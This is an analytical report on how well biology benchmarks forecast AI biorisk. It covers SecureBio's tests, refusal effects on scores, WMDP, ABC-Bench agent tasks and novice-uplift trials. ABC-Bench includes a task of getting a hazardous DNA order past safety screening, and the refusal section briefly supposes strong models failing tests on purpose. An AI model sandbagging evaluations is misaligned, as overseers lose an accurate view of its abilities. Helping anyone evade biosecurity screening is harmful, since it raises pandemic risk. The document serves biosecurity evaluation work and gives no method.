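Asking experts which skills a dangerous project requires is a better use of their judgment than asking them how hard a task is for a machine. A virologist may have little idea which tasks are hard for a language model, but should know a good deal about the skills the project requires. These judgments are still theoretical, because nobody has checked them against real attacks, and more test results would not make them any more certain.

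### SecureBio's index and the experts it passed

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests models for the leading AI developers, launched a public dashboard of its results in June 2026. The dashboard covers more than three years, nine developers and over a dozen measures. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the ECI but with scores from models SecureBio ran under identical conditions. SecureBio reports that the best models have surpassed its expert baselines and that scores are still rising.

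In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on four sets of questions:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology laboratories | 52.0% | 22.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | All below GPT-5.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on pathogens of special concern | 64.7% | All below GPT-5.5 |
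| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a few specialists have | 53.2% | Under 15% |

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the 22.1% figure comes from virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialties. GPT-5.5 also beat every expert on the virology test. Only one expert beat it on World Class Bio, and that expert had answered just two questions.

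Experts did worse on World Class Bio than on the virology test, as World Class Bio's makers intended, but GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both. A forecaster who ranked the tests by experts' scores would have expected models to take longer to do well on World Class Bio. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different question formats and different experts.

The scores also suggest that difficulty may not track risk. SecureBio built the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test around the pathogens that a panel of experts considered most open to misuse, and this test was the easiest of the four for GPT-5.5. A forecaster who looked for danger only in the hardest tasks could miss progress on a test like this one. Four averages from a single model are too few to show how often that happens.

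### A rough forecast for the virology test

SecureBio's results allow a rough check of whether past progress predicts later scores. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched the median virologist on the virology test. About a year later, OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts on the text-only questions. If GPT-4o scored about 22% and o3 about 44%, the gain was roughly one logit.

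A forecaster who expected the same gain over the following year would have predicted about 69% for April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, a gain of only 0.3 logits. The forecast would have overestimated progress, whereas the trends in cybersecurity and general capability predicted progress later than it happened. Some of the shortfall may come from comparing o3's score on text questions with GPT-5.5's score on the full test, which includes images.

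Another possible explanation is that wrong or disputable answers in the key give the test a ceiling well below 100%. Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group, reports that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics (Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*). But the ceiling would have to be about 54% to make the two yearly gains equal, which would mean GPT-5.5 had almost saturated the test. Results for individual questions would help settle this. If the strongest models from several developers all give the same "wrong" answers to the same questions, the key's answers to those questions should be checked.

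The problem gets worse as models improve. Donoughe argues that once models know more than the people who write the tests, those experts can no longer supply correct answers, and tests of this kind stop distinguishing between models. SecureBio is therefore working on questions whose answers come from experiments, such as predicting a result that nobody has published.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a similar attempt by OpenAI. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. The model can't have learned the answers from published papers, and it can in principle do better than any expert. But with only 21 results, a model that called 70% of them correctly would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell one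 generation of models from the next.

### When a model declines to answer

Models often refuse to answer questions on biology tests, a problem that most mathematics tests don't have. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and more than half of the molecular biology test. For those tests, SecureBio compares models on the questions they answered and flags the results of models that refused many questions.

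Counting refusals as failures can change which model looks strongest. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% on the questions they answered, both ahead of GPT-5.5. But each refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. If refusals counted as failures, GPT-5.4 would fall to about 48% and GPT-5.2 to about 47%, both behind GPT-5.5.

Neither method measures how well the model would do if it answered every question, which is the score a forecaster wants. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it answered and refused about 16%. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 53%, if it would have failed every question it refused, to 69%, if it would have passed them all. That range is 0.7 logits wide, more than twice the apparent gain on the virology test over the past year. Leaving out refused questions gives the right score only if they are about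 as hard for the model as the others, and a model probably refuses the most specific and dangerous questions more often.

The same model can also refuse more or fewer of the same prompts on different days. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts, some of which they should answer and some they should refuse. In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. If a capability test counted refusals as failures, a change like that would look like a jump in ability.

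GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task on SecureBio's agent tests and then gave a partly correct answer, so analysts have to record the refusal and the quality of the answer separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that how strictly a model refuses was a distinct factor in safety benchmarks, which is another reason to keep it out of an estimate of biological ability. The most useful results for forecasting come from versions of a model without refusal training, but usually only developers and their chosen testers have access to those.

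### A test that rewards not knowing

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and the version that Ai2 analyzed with BenchMIRT can mislead in a different way because it rewards models for not providing that knowledge. Scores on this version had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and no significant correlation with safety.

If an analyst put these scores into a capability index without reversing them, the benchmark would get a negative slope, and the most knowledgeable models would get lower index scores for correct answers. After reversal, the benchmark's correlation with general reasoning is 0.89, not far below MMLU-Pro's 0.97. So the open-weight models in the analysis that were better at general reasoning also tended to know more of the dangerous material.

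This helps forecasters a little, because a general capability index should predict hazardous knowledge about as well as a specialized one. It also means a rising WMDP score gives little information beyond the fact that models are getting better. The result may not hold for newer models, whose developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to forget it. Such a model could reason very well and still know little about pathogens.

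### Agents that design DNA and program robots

*ABC-Bench* tests what an AI agent can do with software, rather than what it knows. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models three kinds of task, each related to a step toward obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. They also paid biologists with programming experience to attempt the tasks without AI help, for up to five hours each. The biologists spent 175 hours in total.

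| Task | Average expert score | Model results |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments that fit together | 33% | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the runs it did not refuse |
| Getting a DNA order past safety screening | 22% | The models' weakest task |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% |

Every model did better than the median expert on all three tasks. The experts' scores poorly predicted the order of difficulty for models. Experts found the screening and robot tasks about equally hard, but the robot task was much easier than the screening task for models. With only 9 to 13 experts per task, the experts' true order is uncertain, though a larger group would be unlikely to find the robot task trivial.

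Liu and colleagues suggest that the models did best where published methods and documentation exist, and worst on the screening task because it has no published solution. Analysts could use the availability of such material to help predict how hard a new biology task will be. This pattern only partly holds for World Class Bio, where success often depends on unpublished insights. GPT-5.5 scored far below 100% there, but still more than three times as high as the experts.

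Models refuse most often where evidence of difficulty would be most useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. The estimate of that task's difficulty for models therefore comes mainly from the other four models. Counting refusals as failures would make the task seem to get harder as models improved, as would strong models failing on purpose.

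ABC-Bench also includes a small laboratory experiment. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot to join pieces of DNA, and a person loaded them. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts succeeded. The model had done worse in simulation, probably because it did not always check its own work there, while in the laboratory the person kept returning error messages to it until the program ran. The task was therefore easier in the laboratory than in simulation, but it was a standard procedure with a commercial kit, and the robot did the handling that a novice would have had to learn.

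### The laboratory is not on the scale

Almost everything in these benchmarks happens in text or on a computer. Newer tests come closer to laboratory work but still don't include it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data that someone else produced. The laboratory workflow in the GPT-6.2 system card is simulated.

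A capability index can't place a laboratory task on its scale without results for that task. Models have passed every test that looks easier, but that only matters if laboratory tasks are hard for the same reasons. Even a small change of setting that keeps the task on a computer can affect difficulty. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether seven agents could pick the right biological software. Many were right about 80% of the time when asked directly, but every agent did worse when the same question was part of a realistic workflow, according to *Five things (July 2, 2026)*.

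In the laboratory, a person does the work with a model's advice, so success depends on both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from a randomized trial with 153 novices. Participants attempted laboratory tasks resembling those used to work with viruses, with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. The models made no significant difference to completing the core tasks. Across the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a small harm to more than a doubling of success.

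An experiment on computer-based tasks had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI help beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so even on computer-based tasks, a model's own score overstates what a novice can do with it.

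The laboratory trial suggests that scores on the virology test don't directly measure how much a model can help in a laboratory. The test asks about practical laboratory problems, including knowledge that people usually pick up by experience, and by mid-2025 o3 had scored twice as high as virologists on its text questions. Yet the novices with AI had no clear advantage in the trial. They may have failed to ask the right questions or notice wrong answers, or they may have lacked the manual skill to follow good advice. A smaller trial, published by Romero-Severson and colleagues in 2025, also found no significant effect, but it had only ten novices, too few to detect any effect that wasn't very large.

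These results are now old by AI standards. The best models have gained more than 20 points on the ECI since mid-2025, and better models may be able to spot a novice's mistake from a photograph or explain a step before it goes wrong. A later trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview found that AI help clearly benefited biologists with PhD-level training. Those with it scored 0.64 on average for their plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. But the trial tested only written plans, and none was fully viable.

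Donoughe disputes that a lack of laboratory experience will hold models back for long. Skeptics often argue that much of a biologist's knowledge is physical or intuitive and can't be written down. SecureBio's work so far suggests to Donoughe that scientists overestimate both their own abilities and the difficulty of putting their knowledge into words. If so, models could learn much more of that knowledge from text than most biologists expect, and experts would be misjudging laboratory work in the same direction as many have misjudged mathematics.

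Donoughe gives no figures for this and calls the extent of such knowledge an open empirical question. The argument is also stronger for knowledge than for manual skill. Beginners do not gain manual skill from written instructions, and the novices in the trial needed both knowledge and skill. The argument applies best to experienced biologists, who already have the skill, and to robots like the one in ABC-Bench.

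Researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with stronger models to connect the index to laboratory results. A trial with one generation of models gives only one point on the curve, which is not enough to estimate both a difficulty and a slope. Two trials would be enough in principle, but they would have to be large. If a second trial were only as precise as the first, the difference between them would be statistically significant only if the second showed AI help multiplying success by at least about 3.5. A smaller improvement could go undetected and still be dangerous.

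SecureBio is studying the effect of AI help in the laboratory, but the two published trials tested only novices, so forecasters have no laboratory results for experienced biologists. Experienced biologists will probably be the first people whom AI helps to a dangerous level, because they can ask better questions, recognize bad advice and carry out good advice.
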